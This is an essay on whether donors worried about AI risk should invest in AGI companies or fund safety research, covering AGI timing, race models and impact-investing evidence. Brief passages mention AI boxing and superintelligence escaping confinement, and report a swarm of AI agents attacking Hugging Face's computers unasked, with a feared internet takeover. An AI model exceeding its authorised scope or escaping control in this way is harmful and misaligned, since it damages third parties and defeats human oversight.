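# Investing in AGI companies or funding safety research: how donors can reduce AI risk

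## The choice put to donors in 2012

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Donors who fear what such a system might do can either buy a stake in a company that is trying to build AGI or pay for research on how to make it safe. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) described both options in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* He wrote that readers could "accelerate AGI by investing in AGI-related companies", or speed up safety research relative to capabilities research by funding either the Singularity Institute (SI) or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

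An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, for example by finding methods that learn harder tasks or need less data. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause a catastrophe. Alongside safety research, Muehlhauser mentioned research on AI boxing, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through permitted channels.

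The word "relative" matters in his sentence. Suppose that capabilities researchers will build AGI in thirty years, and that safety researchers will need forty to learn how to control it. Funding that cuts the forty years to thirty-five helps, even if it doesn't slow capabilities research, but funding that takes five years off both timelines leaves the same ten-year gap.

Muehlhauser posted his advice on 13 November 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The post has 92 comments on GreaterWrong (2012), a mirror of that site. He wrote for people who already wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction and thought AI was the most pressing part of it. He gave two reasons for putting AI first. Dealing with AI could reduce every other existential risk, but not the reverse, and AI is plausibly the first such risk to come about. Some of these readers had very little to give. One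 commenter was in the last year of high school and could not decide between AI risk and health charities in poor countries, and at one point Muehlhauser gave advice on donating about $15 a month.

Muehlhauser also had a stake in the choice, because one of the options he described was a gift to his own employer. He had introduced himself as SI's new executive director in a video for LessWrong users. He joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in 2015 and is in charge of its grants on AI governance and international policy, according to *Luke Muehlhauser*, a profile on its website.

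### The two organisations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SI in 2000, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SI took that name, MIRI for short, in 2013. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that its purpose was to lower the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". Under this idea, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

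Donors who gave to SI in 2012 to fund safety research were mostly backing a plan to do more of it. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), an appeal published three weeks after Muehlhauser's post, listed the post among the staff's work for the year. In the appeal, SI told donors that it had spent twelve years largely on movement-building, which included running an annual conference and helping to build LessWrong. It had also published more than thirty research papers, and it promised to spend a much larger share of its money on research from 2013. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as the organisation's main focus from 2000 to about 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the appeal.

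The sums were small. Eight donors put up $115,000 to match other people's gifts, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports a total of $230,000 for the coming year's operations.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years. Its closing statement describes a mix of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who studied "big-picture questions for human civilization". AI was one of those questions, but FHI's researchers also worked on human enhancement, forecasting and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, so an unrestricted gift would have helped to pay for those too.

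SI became MIRI in January 2013 and turned around 2022 to raising public alarm about the race to superintelligent AI. It has enough money for the next few years after a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020 onward, then decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

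### What Muehlhauser recommended and what he only listed

Muehlhauser sorted what a worried person can do into meta-work, strategy work and direct work. Meta-work means building up money, skills and a community, which will be useful whichever solution turns out to be right. Strategy work means paying for a better understanding of the problem, by having careful people model the situation and try to predict what each intervention would do. Direct work attacks the problem itself, through technical research, political action or the development of a particular technology. He granted that the lines between these categories are fuzzy.

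Under this scheme, direct work should wait until strategy work has found interventions that deserve confidence. Muehlhauser did not think the field had reached that point. He wrote that most researchers felt "pretty uncertain about which interventions would be most helpful", so they concentrated on strategy. He then listed nine interventions that at least some people had proposed, all with a question mark and four with the words "Or not?" as well. The list includes whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain as software.

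| Proposal | Doubt or disagreement he reported | Where he thought money could go |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI research? | Researchers disagree about which designs are most promising | SI or FHI |
| AI boxing research? | A superintelligence may always find a way out | SI or FHI |
| AI safety promotion? | None | SI or FHI |
| Regulate AGI development? Or not? | Some writers call for regulation and others oppose it | He knew of no group pushing for it |
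| Accelerate AGI? Or not? | Writers disagree about whether sooner is safer | AGI-related companies |
| Accelerate whole brain emulation? Or not? | A 2011 workshop concluded that this probably raises AI risk; one researcher thinks emulation safer than an attempt at safe AGI | No suggestion |
| Ban AGI and hardware development? Or not? | Most people disagree, and the economic and military incentives to continue are strong | He knew of no group pushing for it |
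| Foster positive values in the people who build AGI? | None | Grants for research on moral enhancement |
| Cognitive enhancement? | It might help people solve the safety problem, or only speed up dangerous technologies | Research grants, a brain-training company, or a charity that teaches rationality |

Muehlhauser reported no objection to safety promotion, but a commenter raised one. The commenter argued that if AI researchers hear that AGI will be dangerous because it will be powerful, some of them may believe only that it will be powerful and work harder on building it.

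The list mentions investing once, as a way to accelerate AGI, in the item "Accelerate AGI? Or not?". Muehlhauser did not recommend it. He and his colleague Anna Salamon had argued for speeding up safety research relative to capabilities research, and he cited that argument alongside the contrary view of the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who expected AGI to be safest if it came soon. He mentioned investing in companies as an option for readers who shared Goertzel and Pitt's view, but he named no company. In *AI the Problem with Solutions*, a chapter from the same year, he listed among the open research questions which technologies humanity should move funding toward or away from.

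He was much more positive about SI and FHI. He called them the most obvious choices for donors who wanted to fund strategy work, and he thought that SI probably did more than anyone to build a movement around AI risk, with FHI next. He was the head of SI, but his judgement may well have been fair in 2012, when the field was tiny.

### Three reasons to buy a stake

Taken literally, the 2012 sentence gives only one reason to invest in an AGI firm, which is to make AGI come sooner. (An AGI firm is a company trying to build AGI, such as DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.) A donor might buy the same shares to influence the firm, or to earn money to give away. These three reasons are easy to confuse because the purchase looks the same, but each depends on different facts.

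A donor who funds an AGI company to bring AGI sooner reduces risk only if two conditions hold. First, AGI must be safer if it comes sooner; otherwise, speeding it up does harm. Second, the donor's money must speed up the company, which requires that at least some of it be additional money, meaning the part of an investment or gift that the company would not otherwise have received from someone else. For example, if a company sets out to raise $10 million and a donor supplies $1 million, but other investors would have covered $400,000 of the donor's share, the additional money is $600,000. If other investors would have covered the full $1 million, the additional money is zero. The company then has the same $10 million to spend with or without the donor, so the donor has not changed the pace of AGI through the company's budget.

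A donor who believes that faster AGI development is more dangerous can still invest to gain influence. This donor needs some hold over the firm, such as enough votes to matter, a board seat or a founder who listens, and a sound idea of what to ask for. The influence must also do more good than any additional money does harm. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that investing in an AGI company and funding safety research need not contradict each other if the investor can use the stake to tilt the company's work toward safety. The commenter credited the idea to "Legg", presumably DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and claimed to know at least three people who appeared to be doing this already, but gave no names and no evidence that it had worked.

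A donor who invests in an AGI company to have more money to give away needs the shares to do better than whatever else they could have held, or at least to pay out when donations are most useful. The donor must then give the money away, and there must be something worth funding at that point. *So You Want to Save the World*, an essay on open problems in AI risk, raises the question of timing with a ten-year example. Would the field make more progress if people spent seven years building up funds and sound thinking and then hired more and better researchers, or if they concentrated on research straight away?

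Muehlhauser discussed earning to give separately from the remark about AGI companies, listing it under meta-work as "Make money". He described people who had chosen businesses or careers that would predictably bring in wealth, that they would enjoy enough to stick with, and that would "not create large negative externalities", meaning harms to other people. A stake in an AGI firm could fail that last condition. If Muehlhauser and Salamon were right that it is dangerous for capabilities to run ahead of safety, giving an AGI firm more money does this kind of harm, and the donor has to weigh that harm against the later donations.

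He also worried about people who only accumulate. From what he had seen around SI, he thought there was a good chance that someone who did only meta-work for a while would never move on to anything else. The $15 a month for strategy work or direct work was meant to keep up a habit that he expected would be hard to recover once lost. Similarly, an investor's fortune might grow on paper and never reach a charity.

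The reasons for investing can also conflict. A donor who wants AGI sooner wants the firm to have more money, while a donor who wants only the profit and thinks speed dangerous should prefer a purchase that doesn't change how much money the firm has. Influence and profit conflict when a shareholder persuades a firm to hold back a lucrative product for more testing, since the delay may cost the shareholder money. They conflict again when a donor sells shares to fund a charity, because the donor gives up the votes that came with them. A donor who wants AGI soon may also find that safer conduct slows the firm down. To judge whether investing in an AGI firm is good for safety, one therefore has to specify the reason for investing and check the facts it depends on.

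Muehlhauser called his post a brief guide and said that a longer one would have to set out the arguments for and against each intervention. Before buying shares in an AGI company, a donor would want to know whether AGI really is safer if it comes sooner, and how much additional money the purchase would bring to a firm that other investors are also eager to fund. The donor would also want to know whether a shareholder can make the firm more careful, or whether having a stake in its success makes that harder, and whether the profits would reach charities in time to be of use. Before giving to SI or FHI, a donor would want to know what money for safety research has achieved so far, and whether it leads other funders to spend less or accidentally helps capabilities researchers. Another question is whether boxing is worth funding if a clever enough system can talk or think its way out. Finally,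 if one donor pays to speed up AGI while another with similar aims pays to slow it down, both might do better by agreeing to fund something else.

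## Whether AGI is safer if it comes sooner

Even if a donor's money can bring AGI forward, doing so reduces risk only if AGI is safer for arriving early.

### The 2012 case for hurrying

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) lists developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later as the ninth way to make an AGI more likely to be friendly, meaning that it will act for people's benefit. Goertzel and Pitt both worked at Novamente and were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI system, so they were recommending their own line of work.

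Like most of their opponents, Goertzel and Pitt started from the wish that progress would be slow enough for researchers to rethink their designs and their ideas about ethics at each step up in intelligence. They did not believe anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would be friendly, because the mathematics doesn't exist and nobody has a precise definition of friendliness. Researchers would therefore have to learn from the systems as they built them, which takes time.

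According to one paper, practical work on AGI in 2012 was moving so slowly that it was "in no danger of outpacing associated ethical theorizing". That was a reasonable description of the pace of AGI research, but it doesn't show that ethical theory was moving any faster, and the same paper complains that funders and researchers paid AGI ethics little attention. AGI research is also no longer slow. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping to build their successors. He wanted capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

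Goertzel and Pitt's next premise is that computer hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same ideas about AGI will lead to faster development in ten years than they do today. A team that starts in 2012 and needs thirty years would finish in 2042, as would a team that starts in 2032 and needs only ten, but the early team would have had thirty years to watch its systems grow and correct its mistakes. But the early team also gets the tools of 2032, so its work speeds up when everyone else's does. The last stretch before human-level AGI, where mistakes matter most, may be just as hurried as if the team had started late. Other developers can also copy whatever the early team gets right, which brings the finish forward.

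The case also assumes that AGI will come even if careful people hold back, as Goertzel and Pitt expected. They argued that governments would not ban it early, because ordinary AI is too useful and too hard to tell apart from the first steps toward AGI. Once a breakthrough had made human-level AGI look close, countries would gain too much from ignoring a ban. Whoever built it then would be working in a hurry, with powerful tools and perhaps little interest in ethics. This is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban, but a donor can decline to speed up AGI whether or not there is a ban. Goertzel and Pitt also didn't object to delay itself. They discussed an "AGI Nanny", a system of roughly human intelligence that would police the world and hold back more advanced AI until people understood it well enough. They saw no reason in principle why this couldn't work, though they thought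 it risky and hard to bring about.

### Unused computing power and better test subjects

Later writers turned the point about tools into an argument about hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists before anyone knows how to run an AGI on it. If the price of computing halves every two years, a developer who finds the right method ten years later can run thirty-two copies of the system for what one copy would have cost at the start. People would then face many AGIs almost at once. An early AGI would be slow and expensive, so people would have years to get used to it.

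But AGI firms are large buyers of chips, and their orders pay for new factories and better designs, so an investor who funds such a firm adds to the hardware buildup that supposedly makes delay dangerous. There is also little unused capacity when the firms already spend as much on computing as they can raise. The argument is stronger against a long pause in training during which chipmakers carry on as before, because the first firm to resume could make a large jump in capability. Governments could prevent that by limiting chips as well as training, but such an agreement would be harder to negotiate.

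A different argument for speed is that safety researchers need capable systems to study. Amodei gave this as his reason for thinking that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On this view, an extra year of safety work in 2012 or 2023 was less useful than a year spent on the models of 2026, so it made sense to move quickly through the years before there were models worth studying.

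Amodei himself concluded in 2026 that developers should slow down. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wanted more time to study them. Faster development shortens that time, because researchers can study a generation of models at leisure only until the next one replaces it. And if weak models taught researchers little about today's models, as his comparison suggests, today's may teach them little about much stronger ones. The need for good test subjects is a reason to have capable models and then stop for a while, but giving a firm more money to build its next model doesn't bring about that pause.

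### Differential progress and the two clocks

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended helping safety research gain on capabilities research. This is usually called differential progress, and it doesn't require slower progress overall. *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* summarises the aim as giving the first AGIs a better chance of being safe by design. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that people might be unable to stop or correct a machine much more intelligent than themselves, and so might not get a second attempt. If they were right, the date of AGI matters less than whether researchers know how to make it safe by then.

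Suppose AGI is 20 years away, but safety researchers, at their present rate, need 25 years to make it adequately safe. For five years, the world would have AGI without knowing how to control it.

| What changes | Years until AGI | Years until adequate safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Investors bring AGI forward by a year | 19 | 25 | 6 |
| Donors pay for a quarter more safety work each year | 20 | 20 | 0 |
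| Both | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Investors bring AGI forward by a year, and better models save safety researchers six months | 19 | 24.5 | 5.5 |

If researchers do a quarter more safety work each year, they finish 25 years' worth in 20, which closes the gap. The last row covers the argument about test subjects. Faster capabilities research can help safety, but bringing AGI forward by a year narrows the gap only if it also saves safety researchers more than a year of work.

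The example makes safety funding look easier than it is. A quarter more money may not buy a quarter more useful work, since some problems can't be tackled until others are solved, and some safety research also helps capabilities researchers. No one knows how far away safety or AGI is, either, so a donor can only shift the odds that safety comes first. If safety were 15 years away and AGI 20, bringing AGI forward by a year would leave the order unchanged. Goertzel and Pitt, who saw no danger of AGI outpacing ethical theory, were in effect describing this situation.

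### Helping a careful developer to arrive first

Some donors accept all this and still want to speed up one firm, because they think somebody will build AGI and it should be the most careful developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the crudest form of this argument, saying that Anthropic's strategy was not to build safe AI faster than others could build unsafe AI. He described a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and makes rivals want to copy them. For example, he said that recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

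The evidence is Amodei's account of his own company, and he admitted that although the strategy works better for the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replied that Anthropic draws other firms into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better practices. He considers Anthropic's practices still badly inadequate, so he thinks their influence doesn't justify speeding up the race, especially since Amodei concedes that a firm can also set an example from second place.

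A careful developer may also lose the race to AGI, because developers willing to skip precautions save time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Racing makes all developers more secretive, so outsiders find it harder to tell who is being careful.

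Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this pressure in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's assumptions. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build AGI with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

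When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *d*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below that value to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which leaves a 60% probability of disaster.

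In this model, the effect of an investment on risk depends heavily on which firm receives it. An investment that adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises its lead to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 50%, but the same investment in the runner-up raises the chance of disaster to 70%. More teams also increase the risk, because the top two tend to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 and the enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five.

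The model gives some support for backing a clear leader, but less for backing a careful one. All the teams in it would cut corners if they had to, and the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The model doesn't include dates, so it can't show that AGI is safer in 2030 than in 2040. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival would respond to the investment by raising money of its own.

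Other models disagree about whether a bigger danger would make firms more cautious. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race however large the catastrophe is. If a firm waits, its rival deploys, and the firm would suffer as much from a catastrophe its rival caused as from its own, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a less bleak result, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that keeps rising. They can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

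The two results differ partly over what a rival does when a firm holds back. If the rival always rushes ahead, caution is pointless. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it is wrong to assume rivals will always do this, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. A donor who speeds up one careful firm may therefore make its competitors hurry too. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms also have more trouble holding back together when they can hide their capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, found that knowing one another's capabilities raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival for restraint.

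### Other dangers while the world waits

Other disasters could happen while we wait for safer AI, which weakens the case for waiting. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could ruin humanity's prospects first, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented it. So a donor should hasten AGI only if a year's delay adds more risk from other causes than it removes from AI.

The best time to launch AGI is when the proportional yearly improvement in its safety equals the yearly risk from everything else. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits a simple form of this rule to a 2021 model by Damon Binder. Suppose that AGI would go well with probability 80% if it came now and 81% if it came next year. Waiting is better as long as humanity's chance of surviving the extra year is more than 80/81, which means a risk from other dangers below about 1.2%. Toby Ord's estimates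 in *The Precipice* (2020) for dangers other than AI add up to roughly 9% over a century, or about 0.09% a year.

On those figures, even a small yearly gain in safety justifies delay. The figures might understate the danger of waiting, since near-AGI systems could add to it, for instance by helping people make bioweapons. And a delay that only lets careless developers catch up might not make AGI safer. But a donor who wants to hasten AGI on these grounds has to claim that other dangers are far greater than Ord thought or that another year of safety work would achieve almost nothing.

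*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, gives a more general argument for speed. In their model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is and how much people give up for safety. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more goods and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and fall later. Bostrom describes the dangerous period in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version as a time when people can build doomsday technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth gets them through it sooner. If the period lasts 100 years at a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 18%, and halving its length lowers the total to about 10%.

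That result depends on danger that builds up over time, as it does with nuclear weapons. The first launch of a superintelligence is more like a one-time risk, and taking it earlier doesn't reduce it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell were also writing about faster growth across the whole economy, which would advance protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Investing in an AGI firm mainly speeds up the dangerous technology. Their argument therefore supports economic growth much better than it supports buying a stake in OpenAI.

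Bostrom's paper comes closest to a full answer on timing, and it appears to strongly favour speed. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching would then raise life expectancy if the probability *x* of killing everyone were below about 97%, the point at which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 equals 40. Even if success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

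That calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research continues. The best choice is to launch almost at once if the initial risk is low, and usually to wait one to nine years if it is higher. Very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk only a little, and very fast research favours it because the risk soon becomes tolerable. When Bostrom gives less weight to later years, the best wait gets longer, unless he also assumes that life after AGI is much better than life today.

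In a more detailed version, he separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and fully deploying it. He assumes that safety research progresses very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers have the real system to work on, stays fast for about a year, and then slows. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also expects small changes in the length of the pause to matter more than equal changes in the date when AGI becomes possible. An investor who only wants to bring AGI forward is therefore trying to change the less important of the two, and a firm in a hurry to repay its investors may skip the pause.

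All of these results are based only on the interests of people alive today. In his preface to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but had set it aside for future work that "might never get done". He also told a reader on LessWrong that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach.

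This omission is decisive for the donors Muehlhauser was addressing. If the risk from AI is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, people alive today do best with a launch after about eight months, using Bostrom's life expectancies and giving future years full weight. The wait is this short because they run an average 2.5% risk of dying each year. With the same AI risk and rate of safety progress, and other existential dangers at 0.1% a year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if the launch waits about thirty years. The longer wait assumes that safety research keeps progressing at the same rate for decades, and Bostrom expects it to slow down. Even so, a donor who wants to prevent extinction cannot use Bostrom's 97% as a reason to hurry.

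### The dispute over pace in 2026

By September 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AGI firm, was calling for slower AI development. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. His reasons included the faster pace of research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

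Dario Amodei wanted outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, then limits on the pace of progress agreed among firms in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wasn't asking firms to stop training models. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026). The same report contrasts this with a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, which neither Amodei nor Altman signed.

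Political leaders were less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and keep American dominance. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion, because he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown and supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). Trump's objection is about who wins, so it supports faster AGI as a way to reduce risk only if an American victory would also be safer.

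Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. In the second part of his essay, published at the end of November, he called for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, but he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei hoped an extra year or two would do a great deal of good, while Lifland thought researchers were much further than that from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

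Lifland also thought that America's lead over China was far too short to provide those years, so the two countries would probably have to agree on a slowdown. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. He then wanted it to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he thought the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

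## Whether buying shares speeds a firm up

Donors on both sides of the dispute over pace need to know whether buying shares in an AGI firm speeds it up.

### From a purchase to faster research

A firm gets an investor's money only when it sells new shares, and it can then use that money to hire researchers or rent computers. When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to their previous owner.

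Both kinds of sale took place when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported selling about 1,103 million new shares at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion before fees. Its seven co-founders also sold almost 24 million of their own shares and kept the proceeds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*. About 98% of the money buyers paid went to the company.

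Once trading began, buyers were paying other shareholders. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $82.79 on 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. That fall cut Anthropic's market value by roughly $260 billion but didn't reduce its cash.

Trades between shareholders can still affect a firm later. If extra demand keeps the share price up, the firm can raise the same sum, or pay staff the same amount, with fewer shares. This means its cost of capital, the return investors require for their money, has fallen. The firm may then go ahead with projects that would not have been worth funding before.

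With new shares, the effect depends on what other investors would have done:

additional money = sum invested × (1 − share that others would have supplied)

The firm also has to be able to turn extra money into faster research. A start-up that can't afford the computers for its next model will speed up with more cash, but a firm that already has the cash and is waiting for chips or electricity may not speed up much.

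### Evidence from ethical investing

Most research on the price effect is about investors who sell shares in tobacco or oil companies to pressure those companies. Buying should have the same effect in reverse.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much such a boycott raises a firm's cost of capital. When ethical investors sell, the remaining investors have to hold more of the boycotted shares than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the added risk. The increase is small if those shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, because investors can make room for them by holding less of something similar. In a simple version of this model, the boycotted firms have to offer an extra yearly return of

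*A* × *w* × *λ*/(1 − *λ*) × *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)

Here *λ* is the boycotters' share of all wealth, *w* is the boycotted firms' share of the market, *σ* is the volatility of those firms' shares, *ρ* is their correlation with other shares, and *A* measures how much investors dislike risk. Suppose an industry makes up 5% of the market and investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to own it. With plausible values for the rest (*A* = 3, *σ* = 25%, *ρ* = 0.8), its cost of capital rises by about 0.04 percentage points.

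Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the amount of ethical investment in the American market at the time changed firms' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Ethical investors would need over 80% of all investable wealth to change it by more than one percentage point. They also studied firms that joined or left an index of ethical shares, and couldn't detect any change in the firms' cost of capital.

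Other economists doubt that investors replace one another so readily. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, 2021) estimates that an extra dollar put into the American stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, partly because many funds follow fixed rules about how much to hold in shares. The effect on a single company should be smaller, because investors can swap one company's shares for another's much more easily than they can find a substitute for shares in general. It could still be larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's model implies.

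Even if investors do change a firm's cost of capital, the firm may not respond as they want. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue (2023) compared changes in financing costs with changes in greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue at more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020. The dirtiest companies polluted more when their financing costs rose, while the cleanest hardly changed when theirs fell. Hartzmark and Shue's explanation is that a dirty firm short of money keeps using its old methods, which bring in cash now, and puts off cleaner ones that would pay later. The dirty companies emitted roughly 260 times as much per dollar of revenue as the clean ones, so a small change among them outweighs almost anything the clean ones could do.

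An AGI firm that is short of money might similarly cut its testing and rush out products. But Hartzmark and Shue mainly measured pollution per dollar of business, and a donor who worries about speed also cares how much business the firm does. A poorer AGI firm might be less careful but still less dangerous, because it can't afford to train such large models.

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) models when investors change what a firm produces. The firm can choose clean or dirty production and can raise only a limited amount of money. Dirty production is more profitable, so investors who care only about profit will fund it. If those investors have enough money, a responsible investor who refuses to take part changes nothing. To change the outcome, the responsible investor has to offer better terms than the market, on condition that the firm produces cleanly.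 The firm accepts because it can then grow larger as a clean producer than it could have otherwise. Responsible investors also have to care about all the harm the firm would do without them. If they care only about harm done by companies in their own portfolio, they will not invest.

In Oehmke and Opp's model, a firm agrees to behave better in return for extra money that allows it to expand. This is a problem for a donor who wants to make an AGI firm more careful without making it faster. A donor who pays the market price and attaches no conditions is just another source of funds.

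### Where AGI firms differ

These studies mostly cover large, established, listed companies. Many fund new projects from their profits, so a small change in the share price has little effect on what they do. Anthropic has relied far more on outside money. It had revenue of $4.58 billion in 2025 and had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A firm that repeatedly raises money from investors has more reason to care about its share price than an oil company that rarely issues shares.

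Market averages are a poor guide to early funding rounds, because a firm that isn't yet listed negotiates with a few investors at a time. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, investors can swap small amounts of one share for another whenever the price changes, but a start-up looking for its first $100 million may be talking to only a dozen people. If one of them drops out, the others may fill the gap within a week, or the round may fail.

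Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its listing. Several of them could also profit by selling Anthropic the chips and cloud services it needs to expand (Observer, *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026). Such suppliers have a reason to fund an AGI firm even if ordinary shareholders hesitate, which makes any one donor easier to replace.

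### What $60 million could buy in 2021

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also backed DeepMind, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz was among the other investors. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which received non-voting shares and collapsed that November.

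Anthropic had raised $704 million in the two rounds combined. At the listing, it raised $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from the private sale, together about 167 times as much.

| Fundraising by Anthropic | Sum raised | $60 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| First round, May 2021 | $124 million | 48% |
| Second round, April 2022 | $580 million | 10% |
| Total raised by June 2026 | $141.1 billion | 0.04% |
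| Listing and private sale, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | 0.05% |

The 2026 total overstates how much new money came in. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google's $10 billion purchase counted toward the $20 billion it had already agreed to provide under certain conditions, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier promise of up to $5 billion. Anthropic got this $12.5 billion sooner and without the original conditions, but the two companies would provide that much less later.

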